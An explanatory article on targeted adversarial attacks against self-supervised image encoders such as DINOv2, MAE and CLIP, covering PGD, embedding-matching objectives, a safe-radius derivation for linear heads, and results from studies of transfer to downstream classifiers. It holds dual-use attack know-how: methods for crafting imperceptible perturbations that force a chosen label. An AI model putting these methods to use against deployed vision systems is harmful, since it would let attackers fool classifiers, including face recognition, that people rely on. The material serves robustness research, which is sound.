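# Targeted adversarial attacks on self-supervised encoders and how well they transfer to supervised models

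## What is a self-supervised encoder, and what counts as attacking it?

A self-supervised encoder is a neural network that turns an input, usually an image or a stretch of audio, into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. It learns from unlabelled data through a task built from the data itself, such as matching two crops of the same photograph. Inputs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so other people can build a classifier on the trained encoder with relatively few labels.

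An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model produces a wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that output in advance. Researchers have studied such attacks on ordinary image classifiers for more than a decade. Encoders are different because so many systems share them. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) describes large pretrained vision models as the default backbones, or shared encoders, for an enormous range of tasks. A current example is DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images, according to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) beat specialised systems at detecting objects while leaving the encoder unchanged and training only the parts on top of it.

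Anyone can download an encoder like this, including an attacker. The attacker can then compute an attack on it and try the result on a system they have never inspected. If the attack works there too, it has transferred. Whether it transfers depends heavily on what the other system has in common with the encoder.

### Training without labels

Contrastive learning is the easiest family to write down. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, starts from a batch of N images and makes two "views" of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into a vector z. For two views i and j of the same image the loss is

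$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way), τ is a constant called the temperature, and k runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss falls when the two views of one image move together and when the 2(N−1) views of other images move away. After training, the projection head goes in the bin and the encoder stays.

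The choice of views determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone was not enough, and conjectured that crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, so the network can match them by colour and learn little else. MoCo, the other well-known contrastive method, differs mainly in where the "other images" come from. It was introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), and keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches, computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

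Positive-only learning drops the other images and only pulls views of one image together. BYOL, the method of *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), and SimSiam both work this way. The encoder can satisfy this loss perfectly by giving every image the same vector, which is useless. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that this collapse happens in practice and that a "stop-gradient" prevents it. SimSiam passes one view through an additional prediction network and compares the result with the vector of the other view, which it treats as a constant, so no gradient flows back through that side. With the stop-gradient, a linear classifier on the embeddings reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without it, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level. The DINO models use a closely related method, in which a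 student network learns to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image.

Masked training hides part of an image and trains a network to reconstruct it, without comparing views. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts each image into patches and hides 75% of them. Its encoder, known as MAE, processes only the visible patches, and a small decoder, which is not needed after training, tries to fill in the missing pixels. The fraction hidden has to be high because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill small gaps without learning anything about objects.

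OpenAI's CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Given a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N²−N false ones. This is the same contrastive loss as before, with a caption in place of the second view. Whether CLIP counts as self-supervised is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues note that four earlier papers on learning from images with text described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. Siméoni and colleagues classify CLIP as weakly supervised. Nobody labelled the images for training, but a caption that mentions a dog gives much of the same information as the label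 "dog". CLIP is therefore self-supervised only in a loose sense, and a result on CLIP may not hold for encoders trained on images alone.

### From embedding to prediction

An encoder on its own classifies nothing. Somebody has to add a downstream head, a small model that takes the embedding and produces the answer for a particular task. If f is the encoder and g the head, the whole system computes

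$$x \;\rightarrow\; f(x) \;\rightarrow\; g(f(x))$$

from input to embedding to output. The smallest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, compresses an image into 384 numbers. A linear head for a ten-class problem then consists of ten weighted sums of those 384 numbers, and the largest sum wins.

A linear probe is a linear head trained on a frozen encoder, which takes little compute. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the encoder over the dataset, save the embeddings to disk, and then fit a logistic regression to them. Researchers also use the probe to measure the encoder's quality, reasoning that such a simple classifier can do well only if the embeddings already separate the classes well.

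Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's own weights on the labelled task, which can give much higher accuracy than a linear probe. With the MAE encoder, He and colleagues measured 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet for a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. The same architecture trained from scratch on the labels reached 82.5%. LoRA, a variant that needs less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to the network.

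Whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned matters more to an attacker than the resulting model's accuracy. When a head is trained on a frozen encoder, its only input is the embedding, which anyone with the public encoder can compute. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so its embeddings no longer match the public ones.

### What counts as an attack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial input. If a classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, then an input x′ is adversarial when the classifier assigns it to a different class, x′ is still a valid image, and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of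 8/255 allows each value to change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. Success rates at different budgets are not comparable, because a larger budget gives the attacker more options.

This definition describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model assigns x′ to any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns x′ to the class the attacker chose. On ImageNet, 999 classes count as a success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack. An untargeted success rate can't be read as a targeted one because it also counts images assigned to wrong classes the attacker didn't choose.

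To find x′, most researchers use projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

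Here L is the model's loss, θ its weights and y the correct label. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small amount α in that direction. Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and the process repeats, typically for tens of steps. For a targeted attack, y becomes the attacker's chosen label and the plus sign becomes a minus, so that each step lowers the loss on that label. An encoder has no labels to use as y, so an attack on it uses a loss that compares embeddings.

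PGD can fail even when the model isn't robust. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. Dividing its class scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the model's decisions.

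Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, work on different principles, and Square Attack uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robustness than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the gap exceeded 10%. Some of its components aim at nine wrong classes in turn, but any wrong class counts as a success, so an AutoAttack score is an untargeted result. AutoAttack also needs class scores, so a tester must attach a head to an encoder before running it.

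The formula for PGD also assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires white-box access, meaning that they have the model's architecture and weights. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Systems built on public encoders often fall in between, because anyone can download the encoder but the owner keeps the head private. An attacker without white-box access can still run PGD on a surrogate model and hope the attack transfers to the target.

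All of these attacks change only the model's input. Poisoning the training data is a separate subject. For example, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tampered with 0.5% of the unlabelled training images in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*.

### Four kinds of transfer

"Transfer" covers at least four experiments, which differ in how much the surrogate shares with the model under attack. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran three of these in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Their attacks use PGD on the encoder alone and are all untargeted, meaning they are meant to push the embedding away from its original position. They set ε to 8/255 and compared attacks at the same overall distortion, equivalent to a typical change of about 1% of the brightness range.

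**Same-encoder transfer** means computing an attack on an encoder and trying it on a head that uses that encoder unchanged. Pulfer and colleagues froze the smallest DINOv2 and trained one head to classify images and another to segment them (mark which pixels belong to which object). A single attack on the encoder's patch-level outputs, computed without using either head, cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack computed through the segmentation head did slightly more damage to segmentation but reduced classification accuracy only to 40.6%.

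In **fine-tuned transfer**, the attacker again uses the public encoder, but the system's owner has trained its weights further. The same study attacked three public encoders and tested the attacks on versions fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. The figures are classification accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Encoder | Encoder unchanged | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
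|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

An attack on DINOv2 transfers poorly to a fully fine-tuned copy but almost perfectly to a new head on the unchanged encoder, and adapting the encoder with LoRA barely reduces the transfer. How well an attack transfers can therefore depend on the kind of transfer, even when the attack, encoder and budget are the same.

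**Between-encoder transfer** occurs when an attack made on one self-supervised encoder also works on another that was trained separately. Pulfer and colleagues tested this across 18 encoders and found that attacks mostly did not transfer. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible, but the experimenters could not identify why. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same kind of model, though it was inconsistent even then.

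**Cross-paradigm transfer** is transfer between models trained in different ways. An attacker might perturb an image against DINOv2 and submit it to DeiT III, a vision model trained on ImageNet labels, or do the reverse. The supervised model must have had no self-supervised training stage. DINOv2 with a linear probe and fully fine-tuned DINOv2 therefore don't qualify, even though both are classifiers that needed labels.

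If an attack fails to transfer between DINOv2 and DeiT III, that does not prove that labels make models rely on different features. The two models also learned from different collections of images, and the between-encoder results show that attacks often fail to transfer even when both encoders were trained without labels. A useful experiment has to compare transfer between self-supervised and supervised models with transfer within each group, keeping architecture and data as similar as possible.

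The paradigms are also getting harder to separate. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a single encoder trained to imitate three others: DINOv3, the image-and-text model SigLIP2, and the segmentation model SAM3. An attack that transferred from DINOv3 to C-RADIOv4 would not fit neatly into any of the four kinds, because the two models were trained separately but C-RADIOv4 learned to copy DINOv3's embeddings.

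## How can an attack have a target when there are no labels?

An encoder offers an attacker no labels to pick from, but it produces an embedding for every image, so the attacker can pick an image instead. They choose a target image x_t, say a photograph of a dog, and alter their own image x until the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding. With f for the encoder and δ for the change to x, the objective is

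$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x_t)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance. The budget ε keeps x+δ looking like x to a person. A downstream head receives only the embedding, though, and that now resembles the dog's.

The objective includes no class and no head, so an attacker can run it before anyone has built the system they mean to fool. But the attacker can choose only a piece of content, and the head determines the label. A head that sorts dogs by breed will return the breed of the dog in x_t, and a head that separates indoor from outdoor scenes will return the label it assigns to that photograph.

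### One run of the attack

*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) adapted PGD to this objective by replacing the classification loss with a distance between embeddings. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel whose original value is 120 can change by at most 1 per step and must stay between 112 and 128.

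1. The attacker runs the target image through the encoder once and saves its embedding, z_t, which stays fixed from here on.
2. They add random noise within the budget to x. The pixel may start anywhere from 112 to 128; suppose it starts at 125.
3. They run the encoder on the current image, measure the distance to z_t, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to every pixel.
4. They move every pixel one step against the sign of its gradient. If brightening this pixel would increase the distance, it goes down to 124.
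5. They push any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the edge of it, and do the same for any value below 0 or above 255.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5. If the sign at this pixel never changes, the pixel reaches 112 after 13 steps and stays there.

The sign often does change, because the encoder is not linear and the best direction changes as the image changes. The number of steps therefore matters a good deal. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured how much of the original distance between the two embeddings remained at the end of a run. For the contrastive encoder MoCo v2, with a budget of about 13/255, the median was 66% after 5 steps, 52% after 10 and 21% after 50. With double the budget, it was 22% after 50 steps, so the budget probably wasn't limiting the attack.

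They also checked whether the remaining distance was small enough to fool a classifier. They took pairs of cats and dogs, attacked one image in each pair so that its embedding approached the other's, and classified the result with a linear probe on the same encoder. The attack succeeded for 34% of the images after 3 steps, 63% after 10 and 76% after 50. The main text gives no perturbation budget for this test. The test is also an easy one for a targeted attack, because in a dataset of cats and dogs a wrong answer is usually the target answer.

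*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective, calls x_t the "threat image", and trains a network to produce the perturbations. The paper describes its attack as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. Given the 2022 work with cats and dogs and the older work below, it is at most the first to use a trained network.

Cosine similarity is one common alternative to Euclidean distance, but Pulfer and colleagues point out that some encoders' embeddings are not centred on the origin. When all embeddings share a large common component, any two of them point in roughly the same direction, so their similarity is high even if the images are unrelated. Pulfer and colleagues therefore average the embeddings of some training images and subtract that average before comparing embeddings. They did this for untargeted attacks, but the same problem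 arises when an attack tries to approach a target.

### What to aim at

Using a single image as the target requires the least data, but the image's embedding also reflects incidental details such as pose, lighting and background.

Averaging the embeddings of several images of the same thing should cancel some of these accidents. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) did this with faces. Many face recognition systems have no classification head. They store each enrolled person's average embedding, called a template, and accept a new photograph if its embedding is close enough to the template. An attacker can approximate the template by averaging the embeddings of other photographs of the victim.

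Their method, LOTS, repeatedly moves the image along the gradient of the Euclidean distance to the target. It scales each step so that the most-changed pixel moves by one brightness level. Other pixels may move by less, unlike in PGD. LOTS has no fixed budget and stops as soon as the attack succeeds. Rozsa and colleagues took photographs of 12 people and tried to pass each off as every one of the roughly 2,600 people in the VGG Face dataset. The system's threshold admitted one stranger in a thousand. Every attempt succeeded within 500 steps, with either Euclidean or cosine distance. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the full classifier from which the embeddings came. The changes were small. For the six attackers whom the network had never seen in training, the altered photographs averaged at least 0.987 on a perceptual similarity scale where 1 means identical. This network had learned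 from labels, but LOTS does not depend on that. Researchers still use the method, for example in *FAME* (2026), to move a face towards a chosen gallery image.

The target can be any vector, not only the embedding of an image, because the distance to it has a gradient. *JMA* (2024) argues that an attacker may have no suitable target image, so it looks for the target point reachable with the smallest perturbation.

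With CLIP the target can also be a sentence, because CLIP embeds images and captions in the same space. For example, the attacker can encode "a photo of a dog" and alter the image so that its embedding moves towards that caption's embedding. People often use CLIP as a classifier by comparing an image with one caption per class, so the caption embeddings act as the weights of a linear head. Moving an image towards a class's caption therefore directly raises that class's score.

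### Where the idea came from

This objective is older than most of the encoders it is now used against. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues started from a source image and a "guide" image. They searched for the image closest to the guide in one of the network's internal layers, with no pixel more than 10/255 from the source. Their optimisation did not use labels, whereas nearly all work on adversarial images aimed at wrong labels when they posted a first version in November 2015. On 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network Caffenet still gave the altered image the guide's class in 95 cases and the source's class in none. Other networks gave it the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

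The attack gets closer to its target when it matches a late layer. When Sabour and colleagues matched the layer just before the class scores, about 12% of the original distance to the target embedding remained on average, compared with 66% when they matched an early convolutional layer at the same budget. They also tried replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image. The attack then never removed more than about a fifth of the distance, so the explanation that networks are "too linear" does not obviously apply here. Matching the same late layer in an untrained Caffenet with random orthonormal weights again left 12%, which suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the effect.

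Within about a year, researchers were attacking networks trained without labels. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes an attack that alters an image so that its vector matches that of a target image, which makes the autoencoder reconstruct the target instead. Variational autoencoders produce a probability distribution instead of a single vector, and for them KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, worked better than Euclidean distance. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, compared three attacks with the same goal. One trained a classifier on the encoder and attacked that classifier, one used the autoencoder's training loss, and one matched the internal vectors directly.

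The attack became a practical security problem through transfer learning, the practice of building a small classifier on somebody else's pretrained network. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, assumed an attacker who could download the public network but could not see the classifier built on it. They picked 1,000 random pairs of images and altered the source image in each pair to imitate the target image at the last layer that the classifier's owner had left frozen. They limited the change with DSSIM, a measure of visible difference that runs from 0 for identical images to 1. With a limit of 0.003, 92.6% of the attacks on a classifier of 65 people's faces produced the target's identity. With a limit of 0.005, 95.9% succeeded against a classifier of 1,000 people's irises, even though its frozen layers came from a network trained on everyday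 objects. Success again depended heavily on the choice of layer, falling to 1.2% or less when the attackers imitated the face target at the tenth layer or earlier instead of the fifteenth.

Wang and colleagues also tried a strong conventional attack on the public network's own labels. Fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images caused any error in the new classifiers. That attack pushes an image just across a boundary between two of the public network's classes, and the new classifier has different classes and different boundaries. A label-based attack is more promising when the two tasks share their labels, as in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which uses two image collections with the same ten classes. Matching embeddings does not require shared labels. *Headless Horseman* (2020) takes up the same idea for attacks computed without the classification head, and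 reports a drop of more than 40% in a classifier's accuracy, though that attack was untargeted.

### When a matched embedding forces the label

Wang and colleagues explain their success by noting that each layer of a network receives only the output of the layer before it. If the attacked image and the target image have exactly the same embedding, any head must produce the same output for both, whatever its weights and however complicated it is.

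In practice the match is never exact, so Lei and colleagues require only that the distance be at most a small constant η. Their stated goal is for the two labels to agree. How small η must be depends on the head, and it can be calculated exactly for a linear head.

Write a linear head's score for class j as w_j·z + b_j, where w_j is the list of weights for that class and b_j a constant. Suppose the head assigns the target's embedding z_t to class c. The lead of class c over a rival class j is then

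$$m_j = (w_c-w_j)\cdot z_t + b_c - b_j$$

which is positive for every rival. Now take the attacked image's embedding, z′. The lead of c over j becomes

$$m_j + (w_c-w_j)\cdot(z'-z_t)$$

The second term can be negative, but there is a limit to how negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths. The lead at z′ is therefore at least

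$$m_j - \lVert w_c-w_j\rVert\,\lVert z'-z_t\rVert$$

and this stays positive as long as the distance from z′ to z_t is less than m_j divided by ‖w_c − w_j‖. For class c to win, it has to stay ahead of every rival, so the smallest of these values decides:

$$\lVert z'-z_t\rVert < r = \min_{j\neq c}\frac{(w_c-w_j)\cdot z_t+b_c-b_j}{\lVert w_c-w_j\rVert}$$

The radius r is the distance from z_t to the nearest boundary of its class, so any embedding closer than r to z_t gets the target's label.

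An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how much depends on the head. Suppose the target is z_t = (0, 1), the original image is at (1, 0), and the attack moves it to z′ = (0.3, 0.8). The remaining distance is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. This is about a quarter of the original 1.41, roughly what Petrov and Kwiatkowska saw after 50 steps.

Suppose one customer's head picks the larger coordinate. At the target, the second coordinate leads by 1, and the difference between the two weight vectors has length √2, so r is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The attacked image lands 0.36 from the target, and the attack works because the image's second coordinate, 0.8, is larger than its first, 0.3. Another customer uses the same encoder, but their head splits the space at a first coordinate of 0.25. The target is 0.25 from that line, which makes r 0.25, so the guarantee no longer applies to the same attacked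 image at the same distance. The attack fails on this head because the image's first coordinate, 0.3, is on the wrong side of 0.25.

An attack can succeed even when the embedding lands outside the safe radius. An attacked embedding at (0.2, 0.4) lies 0.63 from the target, far outside the second head's radius, but it still gets the target's label because its first coordinate is below 0.25. The ball within the safe radius covers only the part of the class region that is safe in every direction, and the whole region can be much larger. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* exploits this using only the public pretrained network. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) explains that a linear head gives the same output for many different embeddings, so an attacker can trigger a class without an example of it. The survey adds that a head can stop this if it also checks whether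 an embedding is typical of its class. An attack that imitates a real image should be harder to catch that way, since Sabour and colleagues found that their altered images had embeddings much like those of natural images near the guide.

The attacker can't calculate r without the head's weights, but they can make the distance as small as possible, which helps against every linear head at once. A face system that compares embeddings with a threshold is simpler to reason about because its radius is a system setting.

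Nobody seems to have published this formula as a tool for targeted attacks, but the defender's version exists. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a linear head keeps its prediction on a clean image x, whatever the attacker does within the budget, if no permitted perturbation moves the embedding further than

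$$\min_{j\neq y}\frac{\lvert s_y-s_j\rvert}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert}$$

where y is the class predicted for x and the s values are the scores at its clean embedding. This is the same ratio, with the ball drawn around the image's own embedding instead of the target's. If x and x_t belong to different classes the two balls cannot overlap, since a point in both would need two labels. An attack that is sure to succeed has therefore always left the region where the defender was sure to be safe.

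Nern and colleagues also bounded how much an attack can raise the head's average loss. The limit is the average of the largest shifts the attacker can cause in the embeddings, multiplied by a factor that grows with the head's weights. Both results held in their experiments, but loosely. Across six combinations of encoder and task, the measured increase in loss, after dividing out the factor for the weights, was 12 to 55 times smaller than the bound. For an ImageNet encoder on two of the tasks, almost no test image met the condition for a guaranteed prediction. Some images that did not meet the condition still resisted attack. These bounds describe the worst case when an encoder's embeddings are easy to move, but they are of little use for predicting whether a particular attack will succeed.

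### Why the guarantee stops at the encoder

The derivation applies only to the embedding space of one encoder, f. The attacker measures the distance between f(x′) and f(x_t), where x′ is the attacked image, and r describes a head trained on f. Another encoder, h, maps the same images to h(x′) and h(x_t), and no inequality relates the distance between these points to the distance under f. PGD used only the gradients of f, so the perturbation may affect h no more than a little random noise would.

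The guarantee does not rule out transfer either. Suppose h were a copy of f with all its embeddings rotated. The numbers in the embeddings would change, but the distances between embeddings would not, so a head trained on h with the same safe radius would be fooled just as easily. A targeted attack therefore transfers if h also maps x′ close to x_t, whether or not the two encoders produce similar numbers.

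Wang and colleagues came close to measuring this directly when they tried to identify which public network lay underneath a classifier they could only query. For each of seven candidates, they made images whose embedding on that network was as close as possible to all zeros. A linear head that receives zeros returns only its constants b_j, which turned out to be almost equal across classes. They measured the inequality of the class scores with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the scores are the same. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for every wrong one. The method also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that have the same architecture but different weights, since an image that reached its target on one release missed it on the other.

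All seven of those networks were trained with labels, so differences in training paradigm cannot explain the result. Fine-tuning can cause the same failure because it changes the public encoder. On a flower classifier whose owner had retrained every layer, the attack that had fooled the face and iris systems produced the target's label in only 1.1% of cases, while 37% of images in the untargeted version of the test received a wrong label. Sabour and colleagues saw a similar gap when they tested images made on one supervised network against others, with a perturbation limit of 10/255. On average, the other networks misclassified 54% of the images, a figure that probably includes some ordinary mistakes, but they usually did not assign the guide's class.

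## How far does a targeted attack on an encoder control the classifiers built on it?

A linear head gives an attacked image the target's label whenever the image's embedding is close enough to the target's. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, which Lei and colleagues posted in May 2026, has the most detailed measurements of how often attacks on image encoders get that close. In most of its tests, the attacker had almost complete control over classifiers built on the attacked encoder. On other encoders, the same perturbations ranged from fooling classifiers on nearly every image to having no useful effect.

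### One generator for each target

The attacker in this paper has a public encoder and one target photograph but knows nothing about the classifiers built on the encoder. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the altered image and the target the same label. Lei and colleagues also want the changes to be invisible and the effect to survive fine-tuning and common defences.

PGD would need tens of gradient steps for every image. Lei and colleagues instead train a second network, the generator G, which takes an image x and outputs a perturbation made for that image. The encoder f stays frozen, and training minimises

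$$L = \alpha\,\lVert f(x+G(x))-f(x_t)\rVert_2 + \lVert G(x)\rVert_2$$

where x_t is the target image. The first term is the distance left between the two embeddings and the second is the size of the perturbation. The weight α is 2, so more noise is worthwhile as long as each extra unit of it brings the embedding at least half a unit closer to the target. After each training step, the researchers also clip the perturbation to a budget ε.

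The attacker trains the generator G on their own images, which need no labels. Once trained, G processes a new image in a single pass. The attacker has to train a separate generator for each target, because x_t appears in the loss and is not an input to G.

The 2026 paper was not the first targeted attack on encoders, as it claims, or even the first to use a trained generator. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained one generator per target class, including a version that learned only from the features of a MoCo encoder. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, built a network that takes the target's embedding as input, so the same network works for any target. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used PGD instead of a generator to match images and sounds to chosen targets,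 and more than 99% of the time they fooled classifiers that compare embeddings. The 2026 paper's systematic test of a targeted generator across many image encoders, with separately trained heads on top, does seem new.

### How large are the changes?

Lei and colleagues give no value for ε and no measure of image quality, only example pictures to show that the changes are hard to see. This makes their success rates difficult to compare with anyone else's. The closest earlier attack, AdvEncoder, had a stated budget of 10/255 (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*).

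One of their experiments suggests that ε was large. They trained generators with α at 2, with α at 5, and with no penalty on noise. At 5 the perturbations became noticeable, and without the penalty the altered images looked different from the originals. If clipping had kept every pixel within 8 or 10 levels of its original value, removing the penalty would probably have made much less difference. It seems that the images stayed close to the originals mainly because of the penalty, which discourages noise but doesn't set a maximum.

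The extra noise raised the attack's success rate only from 98% to 100% on the hardest of the three datasets in this experiment, and the rate was already 100% on the other two.

The effect of a fixed α also depends on the encoder. If an encoder's embeddings are short, the distance between any two of them is small, so the noise penalty makes up more of the total. Some of the differences between encoders below may come from the scale of their embeddings rather than their robustness. Lei and colleagues did not test this.

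### Control on the attacked encoder

The main experiment covers ten encoders from the public library solo-learn. All are ResNet-18 networks, small by current standards, pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Nine were trained without labels, using SimCLR, MoCo v2+, MoCo v3, BYOL, NNCLR, ReSSL, SwAV, W-MSE and VibCreg. The tenth was trained with SupCon, which has a contrastive loss like SimCLR's but uses labels to pull together the representations of all images in a class.

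Lei and colleagues trained heads on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (larger photographs of nearly the same ten classes) and on Animals-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animal). They also varied the images on which the attacker trained the generator. These are the targeted success rates, averaged over the ten encoders:

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL-10 classifier | Animals-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
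| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93% | 61% |
| STL-10 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Animals-10 | 99% | 95% | 98% |

The success rates include images that already belonged to the target's class. On CIFAR-10, these are about a tenth of the images, so a success rate of 10% means the attack did nothing useful.

The paper also reports accuracy under attack, the share of altered images that still get their correct label. With the attacker's images from CIFAR-10, this was 10.21% on the CIFAR-10 classifier for all ten encoders. Under a perfect attack, the classifier gives every image the target label, which is still correct for images of the target class. Accuracy then equals that class's share of the data, so the 10.21% is not evidence of remaining robustness. In Animals-10, where classes differ in size, accuracy is 6.48% whenever the attack succeeds on every image.

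The lowest average success rate in the table is 61%, for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on Animals-10, but the rate varied widely between encoders. The attack succeeded on 98% of images for SupCon, 97% for SimCLR and 96% for SwAV, but on only 34% for BYOL, 27% for MoCo v2+ and 21% for MoCo v3.

In the last column of the table, only the attacker's images change from row to row, while the encoders and the classification task stay the same. Success rises from 61% to 98%. For MoCo v2+ it rises from 27% to almost 100%, and for MoCo v3 from 21% to 91%. The lower rates arose because the generator had learned to perturb tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, which did not carry over well to the Animals-10 photographs, and not because the encoders were resistant. Weak classifiers don't explain the lower rates either. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*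 (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports a baseline accuracy of 89% on Animals-10 for the same kinds of encoder, against 83% on STL-10.

In the other direction, a generator trained on Animals-10 succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that AdvEncoder worked better when the attacker's images came from ImageNet than from CIFAR-10. An attacker can collect varied photographs, so the 61% reflects a poor choice of training images more than a limit on the attacker's control.

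The attack did not always fail in the same way. On Animals-10, the MoCo v3 classifier still labelled 55% of the altered images correctly, so most of the perturbations had not worked. The MoCo v2+ classifier labelled only 14% correctly, which would count as a strong attack in an untargeted study, but it gave the target label to only 27%. At least 59% of its images must have received some other wrong label.

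Another reason not to treat the results as a ranking of training methods is that AdvEncoder, an untargeted attack, produced a different order. Zhou and colleagues found that SimCLR and MoCo encoders resisted it best, while BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon were relatively weak. With the targeted attack on Animals-10, SimCLR was among the easiest to control and BYOL and NNCLR were among the hardest, at least when the generator had trained on CIFAR-10.

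The choice of target mattered less than the choice of training images. Lei and colleagues tried nine more target photographs, all from Animals-10, on the SupCon encoder. Average success over the three datasets ranged from 84% for a butterfly to 100% for a sheep, and the lowest single result was 73%, for a spider on STL-10. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have no class for butterflies, sheep or spiders, so on those datasets the attack succeeds if the classifier gives an altered image the same label as the target.

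### What made the attack work

Lei and colleagues argue that a targeted attack needs a separate perturbation for each image. To test this, they replaced the generator with a single perturbation, which they optimised directly and added to every image. They used seven encoders and took the attacker's images from Animals-10.

| Classifier | One shared perturbation | One per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 100% |
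| STL-10 | 76% | 100% |
| Animals-10 | 9% | 100% |

The generator is clearly better on average, but the shared perturbation's results vary widely between encoders and datasets. On STL-10 the shared perturbation succeeded on more than 90% of images for four of the seven encoders, so one perturbation can sometimes work on nearly all images. For VibCreg it reached 99.9% on STL-10 but only about 3% on each of the other two datasets. The shared perturbation did worst on Animals-10, the dataset it was optimised on, which is odd and unexplained. The comparison leaves out MoCo v2+, MoCo v3 and W-MSE. When they are included, the generator's average on STL-10 is 95%.

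The paper's new attack beat five earlier attacks, including AdvEncoder, but this comparison is less informative because none of the five was built to reach a target.

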